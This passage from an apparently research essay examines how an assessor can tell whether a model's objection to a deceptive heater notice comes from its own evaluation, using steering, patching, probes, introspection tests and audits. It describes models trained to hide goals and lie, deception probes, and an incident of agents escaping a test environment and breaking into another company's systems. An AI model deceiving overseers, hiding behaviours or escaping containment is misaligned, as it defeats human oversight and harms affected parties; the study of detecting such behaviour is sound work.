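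*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) measures how often interventions succeed for the wrong reason. The researchers added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so any intervention that relied on them was known to be misleading. When the pathways involved visibly abnormal activity in single neurons, 81–100% of the successful interventions found by an automated search depended mainly on them, on a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she". In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of such a problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the search's successes on a grammar task relied on abnormal activity in later layers when the researchers barred the search from the directions that normally carry the answer.

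The risk that steering acts through a pathway the model does not normally use is therefore greatest when an assessor found the objection vector by searching for whatever makes the model object. The risk is lower, but not absent, for a vector computed as a difference in means, because that method does not select a direction by its effect.

### When the push is too strong

Strong steering puts a model into states that no prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many common kinds of intervention do the same. The difference from normal states is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a mechanism that the model would not otherwise have used.

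Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured what happens as the push grows. They separate a model's preference for one kind of reply from its ability to give a usable reply at all, which they call utility. Applied to an objecting reply and a complying one, their measures are:

preference = log [P(objecting) / P(complying)]

utility = log [u / (1 − u)], where u = P(objecting) + P(complying)

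In an invented example, an unsteered model gives the objecting reply a probability of 0.02 and the complying reply 0.06. Strong steering changes these to 0.0006 and 0.0002. The preference has shifted from 3 to 1 for complying to 3 to 1 for objecting. But the combined probability of the two sensible replies has fallen from 8% to 0.08%, so the steered model will nearly always write something else.

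In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose roughly in proportion to steering strength when steering was weak, then changed more slowly and levelled off as steering grew stronger. Utility was highest with almost no steering and declined as steering increased. Xu and colleagues suggest that training leaves ordinary activations in a limited region, and that later layers cannot properly decode activations far outside it. They assumed this region exists and did not map it, but curves based on the assumption fitted their measurements well. They tested concepts such as power-seeking and personality traits, but not objections.

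When steering garbles a model's replies, the measured objection rate can be too high or too low. A careless judge might count a garbled reply as declining because it contains no notice, while a stricter judge might record that the objection had disappeared because the reply contains no clear disagreement. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) reports that 55% of replies from an ordinary Qwen 2.5 32B were incoherent at the strongest steering setting. Those replies counted as failures to steer the model towards a wrong answer, which made it look more resistant than it was.

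A result on Llama-3.1-8B shows why steering experiments need to control for steering strength. Reblitz-Richardson steered the model along a harm direction, which flipped the moral judgement in 23% of its replies. In a rerun with matched steering strength and random directions for comparison, the harm direction flipped no judgements and moved replies towards "safe" instead. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the claim that harm directions affect judgement on Qwen2.5-14B, where steering flipped 33% of replies. If the heater study had stopped after a first run like the one on Llama, it would have reported a cause that a fairer comparison did not support.

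### Intervening at the wrong layer

An intervention may fail only because it is applied at too late a layer. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1, patching in activations from a harmful request raised the refusal measure by 0.142, but patching in those from a harmless request lowered it by only 0.014, which is indistinguishable from zero. At earlier layers, the harmless activations did lower it consistently. Llama's refusal seems to be set before layer 16, so removing the harmful content after that has little effect.

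If the same patch were applied at a late layer and failed to remove the heater objection, the assessor might wrongly conclude that the danger played no part in the objection. A good probe score does not help the assessor choose the layer, because Gilg and colleagues could read preferences best at layers later than the ones where steering worked. As with the opinion heads, the assessor should use other requests to find the effective layers, then use those same layers for the heater notice.

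### Asking the model whether it meant the objection

One possible test is to ask the model whether an objection is its own. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried a simpler version. Lindsey asked Claude to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's answer. When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Claude usually called it an accident.

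When Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the activations at the sentence preceding the inserted word, Claude now often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason why it had come to mind. It soon backed away from its bizarre explanation for "bread", but in another example it confidently gave a more plausible one. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect. Lindsey infers that the model's answer about whether it meant a word depends partly on its earlier activations, not only on whether the word suits the text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

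This experiment supports a limited kind of self-knowledge and also shows how to make it fail. If a model says that it meant the heater objection, the statement may reflect a match between the objection and an earlier internal state, but it does not show how that state arose. An assessor could test for a match by inserting the same objection into replies to the dangerous request and the short-cord request. If the model disowns the objection only in the reply to the short-cord request, the objection probably fits what the model had already computed about the dangerous one. The model might also be reconsidering both requests from scratch, so the assessor should check whether patching the earlier activations changes its answer.

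Output probabilities offer a way to test this without asking the model. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that chat models are less uncertain about the next token when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. Inserting a reply on a different topic from the one a model had settled on raised its uncertainty. An inserted objection might also raise uncertainty if the model had no objection to the task. But the researchers attribute part of the effect to how surprising the words are, and an objection to hiding a fire risk is unsurprising, which need not depend on any evaluation by this model.

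Lindsey also asked models whether they noticed an injected "thought". At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the models Anthropic had released never reported one. If an assessor instead injects a vector for objecting and asks "Do you object?", the vector can produce a "yes" directly, without any self-knowledge. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an argument that detecting an injection is harder to explain this way, because a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

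A model can detect a disturbance without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. At the most favourable layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple". At one setting, injections also led it to agree 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

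A steered model that says the heater assignment "feels wrong" might likewise have detected only that something was unusual and drawn its explanation from the prompt. While the steering is active, its stated reasons for objecting should count only as weak evidence of the actual cause.

### Models that resist steering

Sometimes a model seems to reject what steering makes it write. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) boosted features unrelated to the user's question. In one case, they boosted a feature for body positions while Llama-3.3-70B was answering a question about probability. The model began by writing about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability, even though the steering continued.

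Llama restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of steered replies, compared with less than 1% for four smaller models. It never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. It recovered most often in a narrow range of steering strengths, which were high enough to derail the answer but too low to make it incoherent. Setting 26 related features to zero cut the number of restarts by a quarter.

Suppose steering suppresses the heater objection, but halfway through the notice the model stops and writes that customers need to know about the danger. The model may simply be reacting to the text it has just written, rather than acting on an original evaluation that survived the steering. McKenzie and colleagues found that reading off-topic text can be enough to prompt a correction. When they gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening as if the model had written it, the model corrected itself in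 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model. The equivalent control for the heater is to place the half-written notice in an unsteered model's reply and see whether it stops at the same point.

Something besides the recent words also seems to have helped the model keep resisting. The steered model stayed on topic better after a natural correction than after an on-topic opening of the same length supplied by the researchers. Compared with a reply that had no such opening, the improvement after a natural correction was 2.1 times as large as the improvement after the supplied one.

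We can infer still less from a lack of resistance, because even the most resistant model rarely recovered. Awareness of the steering doesn't seem to help models resist it either. Rivera and Africa trained seven models to detect injected vectors, and the best detected 95.5% of new ones. This training made all five models tested on factual questions easier to steer towards a wrong answer, raising the success rate by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. This was partly because the trained models stayed fluent under strong steering. A model that goes along with an implanted objection may therefore have noticed the steering but been unable to counteract it.

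### Whether origin or fit makes a state one's own

Philosophers have long argued over a human version of this problem, which is whether a desire that someone secretly implants in a person is that person's own.

Harry Frankfurt, who began to develop his answer in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), held that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it fits with the rest of their mind. An addict who takes a drug while wanting not to be moved by the craving is acting on a desire that is, in an important sense, alien, unlike an addict who is glad to be moved by it. Frankfurt accepted that the desire's history therefore does not matter, so a desire that a person wholeheartedly stands behind is theirs even if a manipulator put it there.

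Alfred Mele disagreed in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), with an example of two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed over her life. Beth is equally talented but cares about other things, so their dean has brainwashers give her a copy of Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up, reflects on her new values and endorses them completely. Her values now fit together as well as Ann's do. Mele argues that Ann lives by these values autonomously and Beth does not, because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her values.

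On Frankfurt's view, a steered objection could belong to the model only if it agreed with the model's other states, such as its choices between tasks and its verdicts on similar notices. An objection that appears only in the reply, while the model still picks the notice over other tasks and calls it acceptable elsewhere, would not belong to the model. On Mele's view, even complete agreement would not be enough, because the vector produced the objection without the model having assessed the request. Lindsey's experiment gives Mele's view some support. In one example, an injected vector made the model accept an inserted word as intended and explain it confidently, so a manipulator can sometimes produce some of the agreement along with the state.

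But a strict requirement about origin would exclude too much. Developers shape a model's values through training it did not choose, so if outside influence disqualified an objection, no model could have one of its own. Someone who shares Mele's concern can reply that influence is a problem only when it bypasses existing abilities, and that a network at the start of training has none, much as a small child has few. This reply works less well for later training, which changes a model that can already assess requests.

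An assessor can reject the first inference without deciding between these positions or assuming that models have desires. Brainwashers can copy Ann's values into Beth, and could presumably erase Ann's values too, but neither ability makes Ann's values any less her own. Likewise, creating a copy of the heater objection by steering doesn't show how the unsteered objection arose.

Fit is usually a more useful question than origin for a company deciding whether to act on an objection, because fit is easier to test and a warning about a fire risk deserves attention whatever its origin. Origin becomes important when someone may have tampered with the model, for example by training it to object to notices that would help a competitor.

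### What makes an intervention informative

The assessor should first vary the size of the steering change, starting well below the size of the activations and increasing it gradually, while recording both the logits and the replies. In an invented example, changes of 1%, 2% and 4% of the activations' average size raise the logit for "won't" relative to "I've drafted" by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5. That steady response is better evidence than an objection that suddenly appears at 40%, where the replies are also becoming incoherent.

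Natural activations are preferable to artificial vectors because patching the short-cord request's activations into the dangerous request puts the model closer to a state it could have reached by itself. This is particularly true if the assessor replaces all the activations at one token and layer. The assessor can then patch only the candidate direction and compare the results, as Makelov and colleagues did. If patching the direction has a large effect but the full patch has none, the direction is suspect.

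Distance from ordinary activations does not reliably indicate that a steering success is misleading. On the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen found that two common measures of distance did worse than chance at picking out the misleading successes. A test on neurons later in the model did better. It keeps each neuron within the range it shows in ordinary runs that end in the same answer, and measures how much of the effect disappears. For the heater, those would be ordinary runs in which the model objects to other requests. The test worked well when a planted pathway pushed single neurons outside their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of neuron activations was abnormal.

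The intervention should also be specific to the part of the request that matters. Gilg and colleagues checked this for ethical warnings by also steering a neutral passage. The effect should also be compared with those of many random directions of the same size. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments for complying into GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, the model's activations moved along the refusal direction as expected. But they moved at least as far along about one in five random directions, so the movement was not specific to refusal.

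Finally, the assessor should predict the side effects before running anything. A vector that carries the model's evaluation of the notice and one that only controls declining would both remove the objection when suppressed, but they should differ elsewhere:

| Test while the vector is suppressed | If it carries the evaluation | If it only controls declining |
|---|---|---|
| Response to the dangerous notice | Objects less | Objects less |
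| Verdict on the notice in a separate conversation | More approving | Unchanged |
| Choice between the notice and dull, harmless tasks | Picks the notice more often | Unchanged |
| Request for a fictional person's phone number | Still declines | Declines less |
| Question about what is wrong with the heater | Still correct | Still correct |

The request for a phone number is useful because a model should decline it for lack of knowledge, regardless of how it evaluates misleading customers. The last row again checks that the model still understands the request. If the results match the middle column, and random vectors of the same size do not produce them, the assessor has evidence that the vector affects an evaluation and not just its expression.

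## How much internal evidence adds to behavioural consistency

Suppose the heater objection has passed good behavioural tests. The model objects when the danger is hidden, whatever the employee seems to think. It still objects after a change of role, and it avoids the notice when it can choose another task. Internal tests take much more work and can mislead, so an assessor needs to know what they would add to a case that is already fairly strong.

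No published study measures how much internal evidence adds to behavioural consistency when judging a model's objection. The closest comparisons concern lies and hidden behaviours, which researchers can label because they usually produced the behaviour on purpose.

### Lie detection at different levels of access

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* compares lie detectors that see different amounts of the same model. Four open models had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under a system prompt that told them to deceive the user. The detector with the least access saw only the question and the reply. Another also saw a summary of the probabilities the model had assigned to the words of its reply. The rest added activations, one layer at a time, starting near the output. The researchers also varied how many conversations they used for training. The average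 AUROCs were roughly:

| What the detector sees | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One layer of activations | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using one layer of activations with 100 conversations slightly outperformed using 3,000 conversations without activations. Each further layer added at most 0.01 AUROC. The gain was larger when the text alone was less predictive. Full access added 0.08 to a text-only AUROC of 0.91 on Gemma, and 0.21 to a text-only AUROC of 0.78 on Mistral.

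These gains probably overstate what an assessor of objections would get. The detectors were not given the system prompt, but the model processed it before producing the activations, so a detector could succeed by detecting an instruction to deceive. The heater request contains no such instruction. On kinds of lies absent from training, the detectors with the most access and data averaged 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. When models picked wrong answers to hazardous questions, adding activations to the reply's probabilities made detection slightly worse. On Llama, the best-equipped detectors scored 0.49 on these lies, no better than guessing.

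The study's other two tasks help explain when access to a model's internals matters. In one, the auditor estimated how differently a small classifier treated two groups of people. This depends only on the classifier's outputs, and extra queries reduced the error much more than access to activations did. In the other, the auditor had to detect whether a developer had reported the classifier's answer to one input as its answer to another. Detection stayed at chance when the auditor saw only the reported answers, however many queries it made, but improved as the auditor saw more of the model's internals. How reliably a model objects, like the difference between the two groups, can be measured from outputs, so more samples will help. Finding out what caused the objection is more like detecting the substituted answer, because several causes can produce the same reply.

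An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025), measures how much access to a model's internals improves deception detection. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the probes had only a weak advantage over methods without that access.

### Where output-only methods do as well

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial could be a lie from one version and honest from another, so the text alone could not show which it was. For one such pair, a probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

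Across all eight versions, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908. A much simpler measure had a median of 0.913. The researchers asked each version "Did you respond truthfully?" and calculated:

s = log P("No") − log P("Yes")

Suppose one version gives "No" a probability of 0.02 and another gives it 0.002, with "Yes" taking the rest. Both will nearly always answer "Yes", but the first is much closer to admitting a lie, because its s (the log-odds of "No") is −3.9 rather than −6.2. Calculating s requires the model's output probabilities but not its activations. In this setting, then, using activations added nothing on average to a well-chosen output measure.

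The probes themselves did far better than earlier ones. Seven of the eight versions came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had performed poorly on them. Hollinsworth and colleagues used about 153,000 conversations containing many kinds of falsehood. Their better results mean that at least some of the earlier failures probably came from the probes rather than from a lack of information in the activations. However, they kept only lies that a monitor of the model's reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged, which removed the borderline cases.

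The model's written reasoning is another source of evidence that needs no activations. An AI judge that read it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on Cooney and colleagues' trained models, compared with 0.65 for their best probe. The comparison favours the judge, because Cooney and colleagues had selected lies where the model's reasoning revealed that it believed otherwise. They consider it plausible that lie detectors can contribute to a wider audit, which they call the "weak hope", but they think the "strong hope", that detectors can support confident claims about what a model believes, is far out of reach for current methods.

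Internal tools can even make a verdict worse. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that the researchers had trained it not to confess. An AI investigator chatted with each version, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. The table shows how often one of the guesses was right:

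| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Completing plain text, with varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turns, with varied prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing replies that a helper model had begun | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only prompts and sampled text. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned their behaviour from documents and had lighter training against confessing. On versions with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Steering towards honesty often made the models confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

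An assessor of the heater objection already knows the behaviour and only has to find its cause, so an internal tool is less likely to mislead them. But if they steer the model towards honesty and it then confesses that it never minded the task, that confession could be false, like these earlier ones.

### Belief depth

Research on implanted facts offers a good model for combining the two kinds of evidence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, and measured what they call belief depth. It has three parts:

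- **Generality:** whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether the model keeps to the fact when a prompt tells it to scrutinise its beliefs, or when another model argues against it for four turns.
- **Internal representation:** whether a truth probe classifies the fact in the same way as the model's genuine knowledge.

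Models given a persuasive system prompt did well on generality, and the truth probe classified the facts as true unless they were blatantly false. But these models often abandoned the apparent belief when challenged. Models trained on thousands of invented documents about the fact also did well on both measures, and they usually kept the belief when challenged. In this comparison, it was the challenge that exposed the shallow belief, and an assessor can run it without access to activations.

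Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter internal test by training probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes identified most of the implanted facts, including some that had held up well in the behavioural tests. The researchers warn that this does not prove the model disbelieved those facts. The invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have detected that effect of the training. Similarly, if a model learned late in training to object to defect notices, its objection might look unusual internally without being any less firm.

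The three parts can be adapted to the heater case. To test generality, the assessor can ask the model to proofread the notice, schedule its mailing or plan a recall, and see whether it raises the danger unprompted. To test robustness, the assessor can tell the model that its training exaggerated the importance of disclosure. For the internal part, the assessor would compare preference-vector scores on matched requests. However, Slocum and colleagues studied only factual beliefs. Giving way to an argument is a sign of weakness when a model knows the answer, but it may be good judgment when the model hears a good reason to change its view of a task. The challenges should therefore apply pressure without offering new reasons.

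Behavioural tests lose value when a developer has trained the model on something similar. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B to treat any statement inside a special tag as true. On simple questions about false facts it had not seen before, the trained model acted on the fact without mentioning the tag 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. They then rewarded the model for acting this way, which made the behaviour harder to trust as a sign of belief.

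They therefore also examined the activations, using a method that translates them into words the model is inclined to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed false facts, but when the trained model did so, they were about as rare as with true facts. Despite this internal sign of acceptance, the trained model gave up its claims under pressure more readily than models trained on one fact each.

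Similarly, if a developer has rewarded a model for objecting consistently to deceptive business requests, its consistency on such requests is weak evidence of anything but the training. An internal measure would then be worth more, provided the developer had not also trained against it.

In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing models, a truth probe predicted some of the models' behaviour but missed much of it. A false statement that scored one standard deviation below average on the probe had about a 7% chance of being one the model would defend under challenge, compared with 27% for a statement one standard deviation above average. The odds rose about fivefold across that range, which matches the researchers' estimated odds ratio of 2.2 per standard deviation. They conclude that behaviour and probes can each mislead when used alone but are more informative together.

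### Whether consistency is all there is to holding a view

How much the internal evidence matters also depends on what it takes to hold a view. On a dispositional account, to hold a view is just to be disposed to speak, choose and reason in certain ways. Eric Schwitzgebel defends such an account in "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002), although he includes dispositions to feel as well as to behave. Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) takes the related position that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer reliably predicts what it does.

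Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test that uses only outputs. They quote Goldstein and Lederman's summary of the predictive view without committing to it. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and asked about each case in 16 ways. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred one number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80–95% of the time. Less capable models were much less predictable.

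An assessor could run the same test on how bad tasks are. The model would rate many business requests, choose between them, and decide which ones to send to a manager for review. If one number for each request predicted all these responses, a defender of the dispositional account could say that the model holds a view about the requests, regardless of how it computes its answers.

On this account, internal evidence would still be useful for predicting what the model will do in untested situations. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values changed. Similarities between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these changes, with a correlation of 0.05, while similarities between activations recorded as the model applied each value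 reached 0.45. Comparing example replies predicted the changes much better than comparing descriptions, but not as well as the best activation-based methods.

On a representational account, belief requires more than the right dispositions. Jerry Fodor argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that to believe something is to have a mental representation of it that plays a certain causal role. In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block argued against relying on behaviour by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a limited length. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block concluded that it would have no intelligence because it would only be looking up its replies. A model with a stored objection for every kind of request could likewise pass any consistency test without evaluating anything. Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model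 use a state in producing its output reflects the same concern.

A defender of the dispositional account can reply that no real model could store so many replies. A model of limited size that objects appropriately to new kinds of deception, chooses accordingly and applies the same standard when advising others must be computing something general. It is then hard to say what a "mere habit" would lack that an evaluation has. The best representational answer is that nobody observes all those dispositions. An assessor sees a few hundred replies, often to requests that resemble the model's training data, and a narrow habit can explain them as well as an evaluation can.

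In practice, the two accounts are closer when testing is limited, because both then give the assessor a reason to examine the model's internal states, either to predict untested behaviour or to find the state that produced the objection. They differ most when the behaviour is consistent across a very wide range of situations but the internal evidence still suggests a habit. In that case, a company that only wants to know when the model will object can rely on the behaviour, but a claim that the objection rests on the model's own evaluation is harder to support without the internal evidence.

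### Combining the evidence on the heater notice

Likelihood ratios make it possible to put the two kinds of evidence together. The ratio for a test result is the probability of getting that result if the model evaluated the task as bad, divided by its probability under the rival explanations:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured such ratios for objections. Suppose the assessor starts with even odds that the objection rests on an evaluation, and that an objection that does is four times as likely to pass the behavioural tests as one that does not. Passing them raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Now suppose the dangerous notice scores much lower on the preference vector than its harmless match, and that this result is three times as likely if the objection rests on an evaluation. The odds become 4 × 3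 = 12 to 1, or 92%.

The ratio of 3 has to apply to objections that have already passed the behavioural tests. If those tests included choices between tasks, a low score on the preference vector partly duplicates evidence the assessor already has, and its ratio should be lower.

A second probe has this problem in a more serious form. Suppose each probe, used alone, gives a low score to 60% of the tasks behind real evaluations and 20% of those behind other objections, so each has a ratio of 3. If their errors were independent, two low scores would have a ratio of 3 × 3 = 9. But if the researcher built both from the same prompts, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that when the first probe gives a low score, the second agrees 90% of the time for real evaluations and 75% of the time for the others. The second result then has a ratio of only 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2:

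| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Behavioural tests | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Behavioural tests and one probe | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| A second probe from the same prompts | 14.4 to 1 | 94% |
| A second probe with independent errors | 36 to 1 | 97% |

Noël found that directions from the same pair of framings are almost identical, which suggests that what most second probes would add is closer to the fourth row. The effort is better spent on a test that can fail for different reasons than the first probe, such as disabling the opinion heads or building a probe from newly written prompts on other topics.

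An assessor should also work out how an ordinary score would change the odds. With the same figures, an ordinary score from the first probe has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5, which would lower the odds from 4:1 to 2:1, or a probability of 67%. The assessor therefore knows before running the probe that the probability will end up at either 92% or 67%. If the company would act on anything above 50%, neither result changes what it does, and the probe is not worth running. If it would rewrite its guidelines only above 90%, the result determines whether it rewrites them.

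### The order of tests and when to stop

These considerations suggest the following order:

1. Check the factual claim against the company's safety report. If the heater can overheat and the notice hides it, the company should deal with the danger at once, whatever caused the objection.
2. Run repeated samples, matched prompts, free choices and challenges. Stop if the objection is rare, or if it appears with harmless requests as often as with dangerous ones.
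3. Decide what probability would change the company's response. Stop if no likely internal result could move the estimate across it.
4. Take readings before the reply begins, using the preference vector, the refusal direction and the persona vectors. Stop if the probes fail their controls on other requests, because their readings on this one would then mean little.
5. Intervene on the explanations that remain, by disabling opinion heads, patching between matched requests or steering the passage about the danger. Stop when one explanation is well ahead, or when random interventions work as well as the chosen ones.
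6. Build attribution graphs only if the decision is important and the causes are still unclear.
7. Ask the model about its objection last, since the question can shift its persona. A deception probe belongs here too, and only if insincerity is still a live possibility.

The table gives the strongest conclusion that each combination of results permits:

| Behaviour | Internal evidence | Strongest conclusion |
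|---|---|---|
| Objection follows the danger and survives challenge | None available | The model reliably objects to hiding this kind of danger, from an evaluation or a well-targeted habit |
| Same | The score separates the dangerous request from its matches, but nobody has intervened | The model also distinguishes the tasks internally, and may or may not use the distinction |
| Same | Changing that state also changes verdicts and task choices, and random changes do not | The objection depends on a state that works like an evaluation of the task |
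| Same | No difference found | The behavioural conclusion stands, and the probe may have missed the state |
| Objection follows the uneasy remark | Disabling opinion heads removes it and leaves understanding intact | Deference explains most of the objection in these conversations |
| Objection needs both the danger and the remark | The score separates the tasks even with a neutral remark | The model distinguishes the dangerous task but objects only when the user seems receptive |
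| The model objects but freely picks the task | Ordinary score, and a validated deception probe flags the objection | The objection may be insincere |
| No objection | Low score on the dangerous request only | The model may register a problem that it does not mention |

No row confirms the statement "I don't want to write this", because none of the tests has labels for whether the model wants something. No row shows that the model's evaluation is right, either.

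### Who can look inside

Anyone with suitable hardware can run internal tests on open models, which is why most of the experiments use Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Developers of the leading closed models control the weights and activations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes companies as reluctant to share them because of trade secrets and privacy. Outsiders usually get much less access than the developer has, even after a serious incident. When OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public.

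Some companies are considering embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with much more access than ordinary auditors. Anthropic announced a partnership of this kind with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026. But embedded evaluators are likely to be few and less independent of the company.

An outsider can still complete the first three steps and parts of others. The varied prompts that worked best in *AuditBench* don't require access to activations, but some require control over the raw text the model receives, which a company may not offer. If the company lets users begin the model's reply, an outsider can write the opening of the misleading notice and see whether the model continues it or stops to disclose the danger.

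If a service returns word probabilities, an outsider can also use the measure from Hollinsworth and colleagues by asking the model whether its last reply was truthful, after the dangerous request and again after the harmless one. If the service doesn't return them, the outsider can sample the answer many times, but this works poorly when one answer is very rare. In the earlier example, a probability of 0.02 would produce about two "No" answers in 100 samples and 0.002 would usually produce none, so telling the two apart reliably would take far more samples.

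When a model is closed, running the internal tests on an open model shows which mechanisms are possible, but not which one the closed model uses. Even open models differ from each other. For example, factual and opinion sycophancy shared a direction in Gemma but not in Llama.

The remaining option is for the developer to run the test. The outsider writes the prompts, scoring rule and controls in advance, and the developer returns the scores without sharing the model's weights. But the developer could report scores from a different prompt, and the scores alone might not reveal it. An independent observer should therefore watch the runs, or at least repeat a random sample of them on the developer's machines.
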